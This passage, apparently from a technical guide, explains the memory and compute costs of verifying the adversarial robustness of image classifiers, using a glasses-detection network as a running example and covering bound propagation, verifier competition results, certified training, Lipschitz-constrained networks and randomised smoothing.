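| Non-zero weights only, tenth 3-by-3 layer | 87 MB | 5.5 GB |
| Full rows for 1,000 neurons at a time | 12 MB | 0.8 GB |
| Finished lower and upper limits only | 0.1 MB | 8 MB |

Storing only the non-zero weights does not loosen the bounds, because the omitted weights are exactly zero. With windows of fixed size, memory grows 64-fold instead of 4,096-fold. The saving shrinks in deeper layers, where each neuron depends on more of the image. To recognise a face, a network has to combine information from the whole photograph at some point, and it usually does so in late layers, which have fewer neurons. A late layer with 512 channels, each 8 by 8, has 32,768 neurons. If each depends on the whole photograph,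 the matrix takes 26 GB, slightly more than a 24 GB GPU can hold.

With batching, the verifier computes the weights for, say, 1,000 neurons at a time, reduces them to a pair of limits per neuron and discards the weights. This loses no tightness either, but it saves only memory. The layer of 1,048,576 neurons still needs over a thousand batches, and the next layer needs its own. The verifier also has to carry each batch's weights back through the earlier layers to the pixels. At a layer of 1,048,576 neurons, the weights for a batch of 1,000 can temporarily take up 4.2 GB.

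A verifier can also save time by computing interval limits for the hidden layers and using linear bounds only for the final score difference. With only two classes, the last step needs a single row of 196,608 weights, which takes less than 1 MB. However, interval limits make the relaxations looser. In the second-layer unit above, the largest error was five times as large with interval limits as with α-CROWN's limits. As a compromise, the verifier can compute interval limits first, then compute linear bounds only for the neurons that still look unstable. The other ReLU units are certainly on or certainly off, so tighter limits would not change their lines.

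α-CROWN has a further cost, because the best slopes depend on what the verifier is bounding. For h₁ − h₂ the best slope was 1/2. For 2h₁ − h₂ it is 1/4, and a slope of 1/2 lowers that bound from −0.5 to −1. If every neuron in one layer gets its own slopes for every neuron in the layer before, two layers of 16,384 neurons need up to 268 million slopes, or about 1 GB. At 256 by 256 this too grows 4,096-fold. Sharing slopes among neurons brings the number down but gives lower bounds.

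Some verifiers describe a layer's possible values by a zonotope, which is a centre plus a sum of fixed vectors, called generators, each multiplied by its own number between −1 and 1. An ℓ∞ perturbation set needs one generator for every input value that may change. After the first layer, the generators form the same matrix as before, and each unstable neuron adds another. Star sets are similar but also allow linear constraints on the multipliers, so they are more exact and take longer to evaluate. Both use little memory if only a few pixels may change. With ten perturbed values, the generators for the million-neuron layer take 42 MB.

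### Why ℓ2 perturbation sets are harder

The calculations so far used an ℓ∞ radius, which limits each pixel independently. An ℓ2 radius limits all the pixels jointly, and bounding each value separately discards that joint limit. According to Chiu and colleagues, the smallest box around an n-dimensional ball reaches √n times as far from the centre as the ball does.

For the glasses classifier, that factor is about 443. At the ℓ2 radius of 1.13, the box allows every pixel value to change by up to 1.13. Since pixel values run only from 0 to 1, the box contains every possible photograph. A verifier that started from this box would have to prove that the network gives the same answer for every photograph.

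CROWN avoids this loss at the input, because the minimum of a weighted sum over a ball can be computed exactly. The loss reappears in the hidden layers, where the lines that replace ReLU have to be valid for every combination of values within the neurons' separate limits, including combinations that would require a perturbation many times larger than the budget allows. If a layer turned the ball into another ball, the corners of the box around it would be 128 times as far from the center as the ball's surface with 16,384 neurons, and 1,024 times as far with 1,048,576.

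Semidefinite programming (SDP) tracks the joint budget with a matrix that has a row and a column for every neuron. It gives some of the tightest ℓ2 bounds known, but it is slow, as the five hours per MNIST image reported earlier suggest. Chiu and colleagues call it prohibitive beyond about 10,000 neurons, while bound propagation can handle millions. For the layer in the memory estimate, a dense matrix of this kind would take 1 GB at 32 by 32 and 4.4 TB at 256 by 256.

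SDP-CROWN, which Chiu and others published in 2025, brings part of the SDP method into bound propagation. It encloses each layer's possible inputs in an ellipsoid as well as a box and requires the lines to hold only where the two overlap. The ellipsoid's axes have to line up with the neurons, but layers generally don't preserve that alignment. Suppose a layer with two neurons turns a circle of radius 1 into an ellipse with half-widths of 10 and 1, tilted by 45 degrees. SDP-CROWN replaces the ellipse with a circle of radius 10, which is ten times too wide in the narrow direction. The method works well on networks trained to limit how fast their outputs can change, since the enclosures then stay informative, but it can lose most of its advantage on other networks.

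Its successor, affine-image SDP-CROWN, describes the values entering a layer as the exact image of the previous layer's enclosure, including its tilt. This description is exact for the first layer, and in later layers its only errors are those carried over from earlier ones. The method also adjusts the slopes of the lines to fit the smaller set. Doing this in full would require a dense SDP constraint, so Chiu and colleagues use a simpler, stricter condition that a GPU can check while skipping the zeros in convolutional layers.

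Chiu and colleagues tested the new method on five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks that were not specially trained to limit their rate of change. They report that it improved verified accuracy over the best earlier methods by 17% to 57.5%, and by 27% to 63.5% with branch and bound. These are big gains for ℓ2 verification, but the largest test images have 3,072 values, one sixty-fourth as many as the glasses classifier takes as input. It is therefore unclear how much computation the method would need on large photographs, or how tight its bounds would be.

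### What verifiers solve in competition

VNN-COMP, the annual competition for verifiers, is the best available check on these estimates, since the organisers run all tools on rented machines of equal cost. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues let teams choose a GPU with 16 GB of memory, a GPU with 24 GB, or a machine with 64 processors and 256 GB of memory but no GPU. The choices were the same in 2026, when ten of the thirteen tools used the 24 GB GPU.

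α,β-CROWN won in both years. It combines α-CROWN with branch and bound, handling many cases at once on the GPU and feeding the constraint from each split back into the linear bounds. The table gives its 2026 results on the main image benchmarks. "Refuted" means it found a valid counterexample.

| Benchmark | Input | Problems | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved | Average time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
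| CIFAR-100, residual networks | 32 × 32 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 | 100 s |
| CIFAR-10, small vision transformers | 32 × 32 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 | 100 s |
| Reduced YOLO object detector | 52 × 52 | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 | 5 min |
| TinyImageNet, residual network | 64 × 64 | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 | 100 s |
| Networks trained for certification | 32 × 32 and 64 × 64 | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 | 6 min |
| Traffic signs, binary networks | 30 × 30 to 64 × 64 | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 | 8 min |
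| VGG-16 on ImageNet | 224 × 224 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 20 min |
| Collins Aerospace | 1.2 million values | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 1 h |

The shares of proved problems are not certified accuracies, because the people who proposed several of these benchmarks had removed the easiest images. They do show that verifiers can handle residual networks of about 20 layers, on images of up to 64 by 64 pixels, in a few minutes on one GPU. The TinyImageNet network may take smaller images than that, since the organisers' overview lists 9,408 inputs, the size of a 56-by-56 colour crop.

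Designers had to shrink the more modern architectures to get them into the competition. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and combines information across them. The benchmark's two transformers have two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters, while the standard base version has 12 layers and 86 million. They classify about 60% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. A rival tool, ACT, claimed proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but this benchmark has few problems that could expose a false proof. For the object detector, the proposers replaced most of YOLOv2 with a much smaller network and cut the image to 52 by 52 pixels. YOLOv2 normally takes images of 416 by 416, which have 64 times as many pixels.

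"Solved" is an unhelpful word for large inputs because it covers both proofs and counterexamples. In the Collins Aerospace row, α,β-CROWN solved all six problems by finding counterexamples. An attack only has to run the network and follow its gradients, so it scales to a million inputs far more easily than a proof does.

VGG-16 is the closest match to the glasses classifier. This well-known 2014 network has 138 million parameters and is tested here with its full ImageNet input of 150,528 values. Its problems allow changes to anywhere from one of those values to all of them. In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 problems. Vibecheck, a new verifier that its developers wrote in two months with an AI coding assistant, proved 16, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT proved 15 each. If the 18 include a problem in which all the values can change, then α,β-CROWN has certified an ordinary network on a realistic photograph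 with every pixel allowed to change.

But the benchmark's description doesn't give the radius, and the difficulty of the problem depends on it. If the radius is small enough, no ReLU unit switches, so the network is a plain weighted sum throughout the perturbation set and linear bounds are exact. The number of perturbed values also matters, because a problem with one or ten of them has only one or ten effective inputs, however large the image. So the 18 proofs show that a verifier can fit a network of this size into 24 GB, but not that it could certify VGG-16 against a change of one grey level in every pixel.

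Other tools seem to have run out of memory earlier, though the published scores don't show the reason. The developers of nnenum and NNV, two tools built on star sets, listed VGG-16 among their benchmarks. Neither tool appears in the VGG-16 results, where Ladner and colleagues leave out tools that timed out on every problem.

### A trial run on the glasses classifier

Before renting a large machine, the owner should attack the network with PGD. If PGD changes the answer for 95 of 100 test photographs at the chosen radius, certified accuracy on those photographs can't exceed 5%. This outcome is likely for a network without any robust training, as it was for the undefended CIFAR-10 network described earlier.

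If a fair number of photographs survive, the owner next runs CROWN on about twenty of them, starting from a radius far below the target and doubling it each time. At each radius, the owner records the number of unstable neurons in each layer and how far the lower bound is from zero. As long as the bound is positive, certifying an image takes almost no computation. The largest radius at which most of the twenty pass is a first estimate of the largest radius that can be verified for the network.

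Somewhere beyond that radius the bounds turn negative, and how far they fall below zero suggests whether more computation would help. If the score difference on the unaltered photograph is 5 and the lower bound is −0.3, α-CROWN or some splitting has a good chance of raising the bound above zero, and a trial with a limit of ten minutes per photograph is worthwhile. If the bound is −400, tens of thousands of neurons are probably unstable, and extending the limit from ten minutes to a day would add only a few more splits to a search tree far too large to finish.

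For an ordinary network that takes 256-by-256 images, the owner should expect the bounds to be too loose to prove robustness, even for perturbations well below one grey level. Averaging the photograph down to 32 by 32 and training a smaller network on the result reduces the problem to a size that verifiers handle in competitions, provided the task can still be done with less detail. The smaller network must also be robust and have tight bounds, and ordinary training ensures neither.

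## Training a network that is cheap to certify

If the trial run fails, the owner of the glasses classifier can train a replacement that is easier to certify. For an ℓ∞ radius, training usually improves a verifier's bounds as well as the network's answers. For an ℓ2 radius, the more successful approach limits how fast the network's scores can change as the image changes, so certifying an image takes one ordinary run of the network.

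### Training on interval bounds

Training lowers a loss, which is large when the correct class scores poorly against the others. A robust network should have a low loss on the worst image in the perturbation set, but finding that image is as hard as complete verification. Adversarial training uses the loss on an image that an attack finds, which is at most the worst-case loss. Certified training computes the loss from a verifier's lower bounds on the differences between the correct class's score and the others, so its loss is at least the worst-case loss. If this loss is low enough, the bounds prove that the network classifies every image in the set correctly.

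The bounds usually come from interval bound propagation, which *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) places at the core of all recent leading methods. Suppose the intervals entering a layer have centres μ and half-widths r. A layer with weights W and constants b turns them into

new centres = Wμ + b

new half-widths = |W|r

where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. ReLU then acts on both ends of each interval. This costs about as much as running the network twice, and it needs little memory even at 256 by 256.

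Interval bounds are very loose on ordinary networks, but how loose depends on the way a network computes its answer. The two-neuron example in the last section had a true minimum of 0.25 and an interval bound of −1.75. The following network gives the same score difference m for all pixel changes a and b between −1 and 1:

h = max(0, −a − b)

g = max(0, 1 − h)

m = g + 0.25

Here h lies between 0 and 2, so 1 − h lies between −1 and 1, and g lies between 0 and 1. The interval bound on m is 0.25, which is exact. Training on interval bounds favours weights like these over others that classify equally well.

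Training also makes neurons stable. A neuron whose input lies between −1 and 3 passes on an interval of width 3, which lowers the final bound. If training lowers the neuron's constant by 3, its input lies between −4 and 0, so it is off throughout the perturbation set and passes on no uncertainty. Smaller weights also help because they narrow the input ranges, making them less likely to straddle zero. With more neurons stable, branch and bound has few left to split.

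Both changes reduce accuracy. A neuron that is off for every version of a photograph carries no information about it. The weights in the earlier example, ±1/24 on each of a neuron's 576 inputs, widened intervals 24-fold per layer. To stop the widening, the absolute weights must add up to 1, which is 1/576 each if they are equal. Random variation in the inputs then shrinks 24-fold per layer, and the neuron responds strongly only to patterns on which nearly all its inputs agree.

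Networks trained on tighter bounds have generally done worse than those trained on interval bounds, the loosest kind, even though tighter bounds ought to help. De Palma attributes the success of interval bounds to their relative smoothness and continuity. More recent methods keep interval bounds but give them less weight. One of these, CC-IBP, trains on a weighted average of two score differences, one from an attack and one from the interval bound. If the attack leaves a difference of 2, the bound is −6 and the bound's weight is 0.1, the average is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 6 = 1.2. Interval bounds are usually too loose to certify the finished network, so a branch-and-bound verifier with tighter bounds has to do it. De Palma allowed this verifier up to 600 seconds per image.

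De Palma's own method, CC-Dist, adds a teacher, an adversarially trained network of the same design. Training also pushes the values in the new network's last hidden layer toward the teacher's, both under attack and at the ends of their intervals. The results are averages over six training runs of a seven-layer network.

| Dataset | Image side | ℓ∞ radius | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
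|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32 | 2/255 | 81.59% | 70.62% | 64.43% |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 | 8/255 | 55.18% | 36.40% | 35.05% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 64 | 1/255 | 43.86% | 32.30% | 27.61% |
| ImageNet, reduced | 64 | 1/255 | 28.62% | 18.35% | 14.12% |

On reduced ImageNet, the teacher improved CC-IBP's clean accuracy by about two percentage points and its certified accuracy by about half a percentage point. De Palma presents the results as a new state of the art for ReLU networks.

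The students were less accurate than their teachers on clean images but easier to certify. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the teacher had a clean accuracy of 88.23% and its student 81.55%, but on the first 500 test images the verifier certified 1.2% for the teacher and 64.4% for the student. On reduced ImageNet, the student's clean accuracy was 12 points lower than the teacher's, and the verifier certified none of the first 500 images for the teacher and 5.6% for the student. Those 500 images must be harder than average, since the full test set gave about 14%. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, where the teacher helped little, De Palma suspects a fundamental limitation of ReLU networks, because networks with a controlled Lipschitz constant do better there.

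The images in these experiments are at most 64 by 64 pixels, and De Palma left reduced ImageNet out of the tests of three other training methods because of the computation it would require. The owner can still use a 64-by-64 network on large photographs by first averaging 4-by-4 blocks of pixels, which leaves an ℓ∞ radius unchanged. The 14% should not discourage the owner, because that network classified images into 1,000 classes and the glasses classifier has only two.

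### From a Lipschitz constant to a certified radius

For an ℓ2 radius, a network can carry most of the proof in its weights. A function's Lipschitz constant L is the most its output can change per unit of change in its input, with both changes measured here by the ℓ2 distance. If a perturbation has size ε, the list of class scores moves by at most Lε. The margin between two scores changes fastest when one falls and the other rises by the same amount. A movement of length Lε then takes Lε/√2 from one score and adds Lε/√2 to the other, which reduces the margin by √2 × Lε. The answer can't change before the margin reaches zero, so

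certified radius = margin / (√2 × L).

In the first glasses-classifier example, the margin was 1.7. If the network's Lipschitz constant is 1, the certified radius is 1.7/√2 = 1.20, which exceeds the owner's target of 1.13. A photograph with scores of 1.5 and 0.2 has a radius of 0.92, so it gets no certificate at 1.13. Each calculation takes one run of the network and one division. With two classes, the owner can also train a network with a single score, positive for glasses and negative otherwise. The radius is then the size of the score divided by the Lipschitz constant, without the √2.

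A margin does not determine the certified radius unless the Lipschitz constant L is known. Multiplying all of a network's scores by ten multiplies both the margin and L by ten, so the radius does not change. A small L is not enough either, because a network with L = 1 can still have tiny margins. Training therefore also has to enlarge the margins. For a radius of 1.13 with L = 1, the loss should penalise any photograph whose margin is below √2 × 1.13 = 1.60.

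### Why multiplying layer constants gives loose bounds

Almost every standard network has a finite Lipschitz constant, but computing it exactly is NP-hard even for shallow ReLU networks, according to *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025). The product of the layers' constants is an upper bound that is easier to compute. A layer's constant is the spectral norm of its weight matrix, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. ReLU never enlarges a change in its input, so its constant is 1.

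The product is a valid bound but often far too large, because multiplying the constants treats all the layers as if they stretched the same direction most. Suppose one layer doubles one value and halves another, and the next halves the first and doubles the second. Each layer has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave every input unchanged, so their true constant is 1. Ten such pairs have a product of 4¹⁰, or about a million, so a margin of 1.7 would give a certified radius of about a millionth instead of 1.20.

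Semidefinite programming gives a tighter bound on the constant, but according to ul Abdeen and colleagues, the computation it requires grows with the cube of the number of ReLU units. A network with 64 times as many units at 256 by 256 pixels as at 32 by 32 would need about 262,000 times as much computation.

Orthogonal matrices avoid the problem. Like a rotation or a reflection, an orthogonal matrix leaves the length of every vector unchanged, so it stretches no direction more than another. A stack of a hundred orthogonal layers therefore has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1, which is also the product of the layers' individual constants. ReLU would make the bound loose again because it erases every change to a neuron that is off. Lipschitz networks mostly use activation functions that preserve the length of changes, such as MinMax, which sorts values in pairs.

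The difficulty is keeping the matrices orthogonal while training changes them. Brau and colleagues describe several ways to do this. A penalty in the loss can make each matrix only approximately orthogonal. A fixed formula can turn unconstrained parameters into an exactly orthogonal matrix, but it adds computation to every training step. The training algorithm can also move directly from one orthogonal matrix to another.

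The formula approach takes a lot of computation for convolutions. A Fourier transform splits a convolution into separate matrices, one for each spatial frequency, and the formula has to make each matrix orthogonal. There are as many frequencies as positions in the layer, so a 256 by 256 layer has 64 times as many matrices as a 32 by 32 layer.

### LiResNet and the first ImageNet results

In 2023, methods that made convolutions orthogonal did not easily fit into memory at ImageNet's resolution of 224 by 224 pixels. Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling in Depth*, used ordinary convolutions at this resolution and, to their knowledge, were the first to report deterministic certified accuracy on ImageNet. They used an earlier method called GloRo, which estimates each layer's Lipschitz constant during training and includes the product of these constants in the loss, so that training keeps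 the product small.

The main change was to the residual block, the standard component of deep image networks. A residual block adds its input x to the output of a small network g, giving x + g(x). If g has Lipschitz constant K, the usual bound for the block is 1 + K, which is exact only if g(x) changes in the same direction as x. In many dimensions, two directions are usually close to perpendicular. If K is 0.5, the bound over 18 blocks is 1.5¹⁸, or about 1,480. If the changes in x and g(x) were always perpendicular, each block would stretch a change by at most √1.25, and all 18 together by at most about 7.5.

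Hu and colleagues replaced g with a single convolution and moved the nonlinear step, MinMax, outside the block. Adding x to a convolution of x gives another convolution, with 1 added to the weight that connects each channel to itself at the same position. A few repeated multiplications then estimate the constant of the whole block directly. On CIFAR-100, the certified accuracy of the resulting network, LiResNet, rose from 35.4% with 6 blocks to 36.0% with 18. The certified accuracy of an ordinary convolutional network fell from 33.9% with 6 blocks to 28.2% with 12, and the network failed to train with 18.

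They also replaced GloRo's loss, which pushed back only the strongest competing class. Early in training on Tiny-ImageNet, that class changed from one pass through the data to the next for more than 30% of the images, compared with about 10% on CIFAR-10. The new loss, EMMA, pushes back all the wrong classes at once by raising each one's score by the most it could gain on the correct class within the radius.

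LiResNet's first layer limits the computation needed for large images by cutting a 224-by-224 photograph into 14-by-14 patches and turning each patch into one position on a 16-by-16 grid. The CIFAR and Tiny-ImageNet versions use the same grid with smaller patches, so beyond the first layer, a network of a given width needs the same amount of computation at every resolution. Each 14-by-14 patch holds 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 values, and the ImageNet network has 588 channels, which is enough for the first layer to keep all the information. For 256-by-256 photographs, 16-by-16 patches would give the same grid but need 768 channels to do this.

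At an ℓ2 radius of 1 on ImageNet, LiResNet had a clean accuracy of 23.0%, an accuracy of 18.8% under attack and a certified accuracy of 14.2%.

### BRONet and LipNeXt

BRONet, which Bo-Han Lai and colleagues published in 2025, returned to exactly orthogonal convolutions with a cheaper formula. Given a matrix θ with fewer columns than rows, it computes

I − 2θ(θᵀθ)⁻¹θᵀ

where I is the matrix that changes nothing. The result reverses every direction that the columns of θ span and leaves all perpendicular directions alone, so it is a reflection and preserves length. If θ is the single column (1, 1), the formula sends the point (x, y) to (−y, −x). BRONet applies this at every spatial frequency, which requires complex numbers throughout training and rules out the fast low-precision arithmetic of current GPUs.

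Hu and colleagues removed both the formula and the convolutions in LipNeXt, published in January 2026. Its weight matrices start out orthogonal, and each training step multiplies a matrix by a small rotation. To find the rotation, the algorithm discards the part of the usual update that would stretch the matrix. What remains is a matrix A whose entries change sign when mirrored across the diagonal, and the exponential of any such matrix is a rotation:

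exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …

Computing the exponential exactly at every step would be too slow. Large networks train with small steps, so A is small and the first few terms of the series approximate the exponential closely. LipNeXt stops at A² when the size of A (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is below 0.05 and adds terms for larger updates. The approximation adds at most five matrix multiplications per update.

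The truncation error matters because the certificate assumes exact orthogonality. In two dimensions, an update of size 0.05 truncated at A² lengthens vectors by about two parts in ten million. After 100,000 such updates, the matrix would stretch vectors by 2%, and 32 layers of such matrices would stretch them by almost a factor of two. Every claimed radius would then be nearly twice the true one. LipNeXt therefore replaces each matrix with the nearest exactly orthogonal one after every pass through the data. Without this step, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 fell from 73.2% to 72.3%.

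A network without convolutions needs another way to combine neighbouring positions. Hu and colleagues proved that a filter acting on one channel, with the image wrapping round at its edges, preserves length only if it has a single non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter shifts the image and may flip its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts a quarter of its channels by one position, a sixteenth in each of the four directions, and leaves the rest in place. An orthogonal matrix mixes the channels before the shift and its inverse undoes the mixing afterwards, so different blocks can shift different combinations of channels. The block then applies a second orthogonal matrix and takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels, which is the nonlinear step. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 85.0% with this design, 62.2% without any shifts and 79.0% when all the channels were shifted.

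Each block contains two square matrices, so a network with 32 blocks and 4,096 channels has 32 × 2 × 4,096² weights, or about 1.1 billion. With 5,792 channels it has about 2.1 billion.

### Results on ImageNet and smaller images

Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for the two customary ImageNet radii, so the figures for 36/255 and for 1 come from different networks.

| Network | Parameters | Clean / certified at 36/255 | Clean / certified at 1 | Minutes per epoch |
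|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6% / 35.0% | 23.0% / 14.2% | 5.3 |
| BRONet | 86 million | 49.3% / 37.6% | – | 10.5 |
| BRONet with generated images | 86 million | 52.3% / 40.7% | – | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9% / 40.3% | 40.2% / 21.1% | 8.9 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0% / 41.2% | 41.0% / 22.4% | 17.8 |

The 23.0% is LiResNet's clean accuracy as first published. The LipNeXt paper lists 18.8% instead, which was the accuracy under attack.

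LipNeXt's advantage is much larger at a radius of 1 than at 36/255. At the smaller radius, the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt has a certified accuracy 3.6 points higher than BRONet's, but the gap shrinks to half a point when BRONet trains on additional images from a generative model. LipNeXt used no such images on ImageNet, so it might gain from them too. At a radius of 1, LipNeXt's certified accuracy is eight points higher than LiResNet's, and its accuracy on unaltered photographs is 18 points higher.

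On Tiny-ImageNet at 36/255, LipNeXt with 256 million parameters reached 35.0% certified accuracy, compared with 29.0% for BRONet. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 73.2% and 70.6%. With generated images and 512 million parameters, LipNeXt reached 92.7% clean and 81.7% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10.

The next table sets LipNeXt's results, all without generated images, side by side at radii that allow nearly the same change per pixel.

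| Dataset | Image side | Classes | ℓ2 radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32 | 10 | 36/255 | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 32 | 100 | 36/255 | 57.4% | 44.1% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 64 | 200 | 72/255 | 45.5% | 25.9% |
| ImageNet | 224 | 1,000 | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

Certified accuracy is 29 points lower on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, although their images are the same size. It is less than four points lower on ImageNet than on Tiny-ImageNet, although ImageNet has images 3.5 times as wide and five times as many classes. The ImageNet network is about eight times larger, which partly explains the small difference, but image size is not the main reason for the low certified accuracy on ImageNet.

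### What limits these networks

The LiResNet experiments help separate the effect of the number of classes from that of image size. At a radius of 1 and 224 pixels per side, certified accuracy was 14.2% with all 1,000 ImageNet classes and 37.4% with a random 100 of them (another random 100 gave 34.3%). On CIFAR-100, which also has 100 classes, the best LiResNet reached 36.3% at the same strength per pixel. Making the images seven times as wide therefore hardly lowered accuracy, though the pictures differ and the ImageNet network was wider. The trend with the number of classes can't be extrapolated to the glasses classifier, because the curve that fits these numbers would give a two-class task more than 100% accuracy, but it does suggest that such a task is far easier to certify than any standard benchmark.

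Larger networks help, but slowly. Hu and colleagues measured how LipNeXt scales on 400 ImageNet classes at a radius of 1, using 32 blocks.

| Channels | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 40.5% | 22.9% |
| 1,456 | 43.5% | 24.5% |
| 2,048 | 45.8% | 26.2% |
| 2,896 | 48.5% | 28.2% |
| 4,096 | 51.7% | 30.0% |

The network in each row has twice as many parameters as the one above, and its certified accuracy is 1.6 to 2 points higher. Adding depth stops helping sooner. With 2,048 channels, certified accuracy rose from 22.4% with 8 blocks to 26.2% with 32, then levelled off at 26.9% with 64 and 26.8% with 128. On the full dataset, going from one to two billion parameters added 1.3 points at a radius of 1. At that rate, reaching 50% would take about 21 more doublings, or a network two million times larger.

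Training at the present size takes a manageable amount of compute. The times in the ImageNet table are for one machine with eight H100 GPUs, and an epoch is one pass through the training images. The LipNeXt paper doesn't give the number of epochs. If it used 400, as LiResNet did on ImageNet, the largest network took about five days to train, or 950 GPU-hours.

Most of the shortfall comes from photographs that the networks misclassify. At a radius of 1, LiResNet had 18.8% accuracy under attack and 14.2% certified accuracy, so a perfect verifier could add at most 4.6 points. The network misclassified the other 81% of the photographs, either before the attack or because of it. Nobody has published LipNeXt's accuracy under the same attack, but its clean accuracy is 41.0%, so it also misclassifies more than half of the unperturbed ImageNet photographs, compared with about a quarter or less for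 ordinary networks.

The global constraint limits how fast the scores change everywhere, including among images that look like static, but in principle it excludes no robust two-class classifier. Any two-class classifier can be expressed by giving each image a score equal to its distance from the nearest image with the other label, with a minus sign for "no glasses". Moving an image changes this score by at most the distance moved, so its Lipschitz constant is 1, and the certified radius is the exact distance to the boundary. Brau and colleagues call networks that aim for this score signed distance classifiers. However, a network may need to be very large to compute such a score, and training may not find it.

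The constraint on the Lipschitz constant also interacts with the loss. In July 2026, Chiron and colleagues reported that a network with a constant of about 32 was much more accurate than one with a constant of 1. After each epoch, their method, LiST, lowers the constant if the network is overconfident on held-out images and raises it if the network is underconfident. A higher constant shrinks the certified radius for a given margin, so LiST mainly sets the balance between accuracy and robustness. Chiron and colleagues tested it on images of up to 64 by 64 pixels.

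Switching to a transformer is not an easy solution either. Attention, the central operation in transformers, has no finite Lipschitz constant because it multiplies its input by weights that depend on that input. As of October 2026, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer with certificates at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

The owner of the glasses classifier can check whether the task allows a radius of 1.13. For a classifier to be robust at two photographs with different answers, they must be at least 2.26 apart, twice the radius. Suppose a wire frame covers 400 pixels with a contrast of 0.5 in all three colours. Painting it out changes 1,200 values by 0.5 each, an ℓ2 distance of about 17. This is nearly eight times the required distance, so even thin frames differ enough from bare skin. The main uncertainty is whether training can find a suitable network.

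A reasonable first attempt is a LipNeXt with 1,024 channels, 64 million parameters, patches of 16 by 16 pixels and a single output score. LipNeXt's ImageNet networks were trained at up to 1.5 times the radius they had to certify, which would be 1.70 for the glasses classifier. The main danger is too little data. On CIFAR, enlarging LipNeXt beyond a certain size raised clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy until Hu and colleagues added generated images. CelebA-HQ has only 30,000 faces, fewer than CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. The owner should therefore hold back some faces, track certified accuracy on them at a radius of 1.13, and add generated faces to the training data if certified accuracy falls while clean accuracy still rises.

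## Certifying by averaging over random noise

Unlike interval training and Lipschitz constraints, which restrict what a network can compute, randomised smoothing leaves the network as it is. It adds random noise to many copies of a photograph, runs the network on each copy and returns the most common answer. If that answer leads by a large enough margin, no small change to the photograph can alter it.

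### From votes to a radius

To make a noisy copy, the system adds an independent random number to each value in the photograph. The numbers come from a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The original network is called the base classifier, and the system that takes the vote is the smoothed classifier. Let p₁ be the probability that the base classifier gives the most likely class on a noisy copy, and p₂ the probability that it gives the runner-up. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, proves that the smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every perturbation with an ℓ2 size below

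R = σ/2 × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

Φ(z) is the share of the area under a standard bell curve that lies to the left of z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ(1) is about 0.841, so Φ⁻¹(0.841) is about 1. With two classes, p₂ equals 1 − p₁ and the formula becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(p₁).

The proof compares two clouds of noisy images, one around the photograph x and one around a perturbed version at distance r. The base classifier answers "glasses" on a region of image space that holds a share p₁ of the first cloud. Because the proof assumes nothing else about the network, it must cover the worst case, in which this region holds the smallest possible share of the second cloud. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on hypothesis tests, the worst-case region is everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to the perturbation. The boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(p₁) beyond x. As long as r is smaller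 than this distance, the region holds more than half of the second cloud, and "glasses" still wins the vote.

The formula gives the exact radius for linear classifiers because their boundaries are flat. The three-value classifier with weights 2, −1 and 2 had a score difference of 0.9 and an ℓ2 radius of 0.3. Noise with σ = 0.3 typically changes that difference by 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, so the difference stays positive on Φ(1) = 84.1% of noisy copies, and the formula gives the same radius, R = 0.3 × 1 = 0.3. For other classifiers the true radius can be far larger, but Cohen and colleagues also prove that nobody can derive a larger one from p₁ and p₂ alone.

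Nobody can compute p₁ exactly for a neural network, so the system estimates it:

1. Run the base classifier on 100 noisy copies and note the most common class.
2. Run it on 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how many get that class.
3. From the count, compute a lower confidence limit for p₁, a number that has at most a 0.1% chance of being above the true p₁.
4. If the limit is above one half, return the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(limit). Otherwise abstain.

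Suppose the owner of the glasses classifier uses σ = 0.5, and the network answers "glasses" on 99,000 of the 100,000 copies. The lower confidence limit is about 98.9%, and Φ⁻¹(0.989) is 2.29, so the certified radius is 0.5 × 2.29 = 1.145, just above the target of 1.13. With 98,000 "glasses" answers, the radius would be 1.01, below the target.

The noise is much larger than the perturbations it protects against. At σ = 0.5, it typically changes each pixel value by about 127 grey levels, and its ℓ2 norm on a 256-by-256 photograph is about 222, nearly 200 times the target radius. A network trained only on clean photographs has had no exposure to such noise, so Cohen and colleagues trained their base classifiers on images with the same noise level.

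### What the samples cost

Each vote is one run of the network, called a forward pass. The method does not bound any neuron, so it needs none of the matrices that would take 825 GB for one layer at 256 by 256 pixels. It also works with any type of layer, including attention layers that have no finite Lipschitz constant. Anyone who can run a network can certify its smoothed version, and the compute required is the number of noisy copies of the image times the compute for one run.

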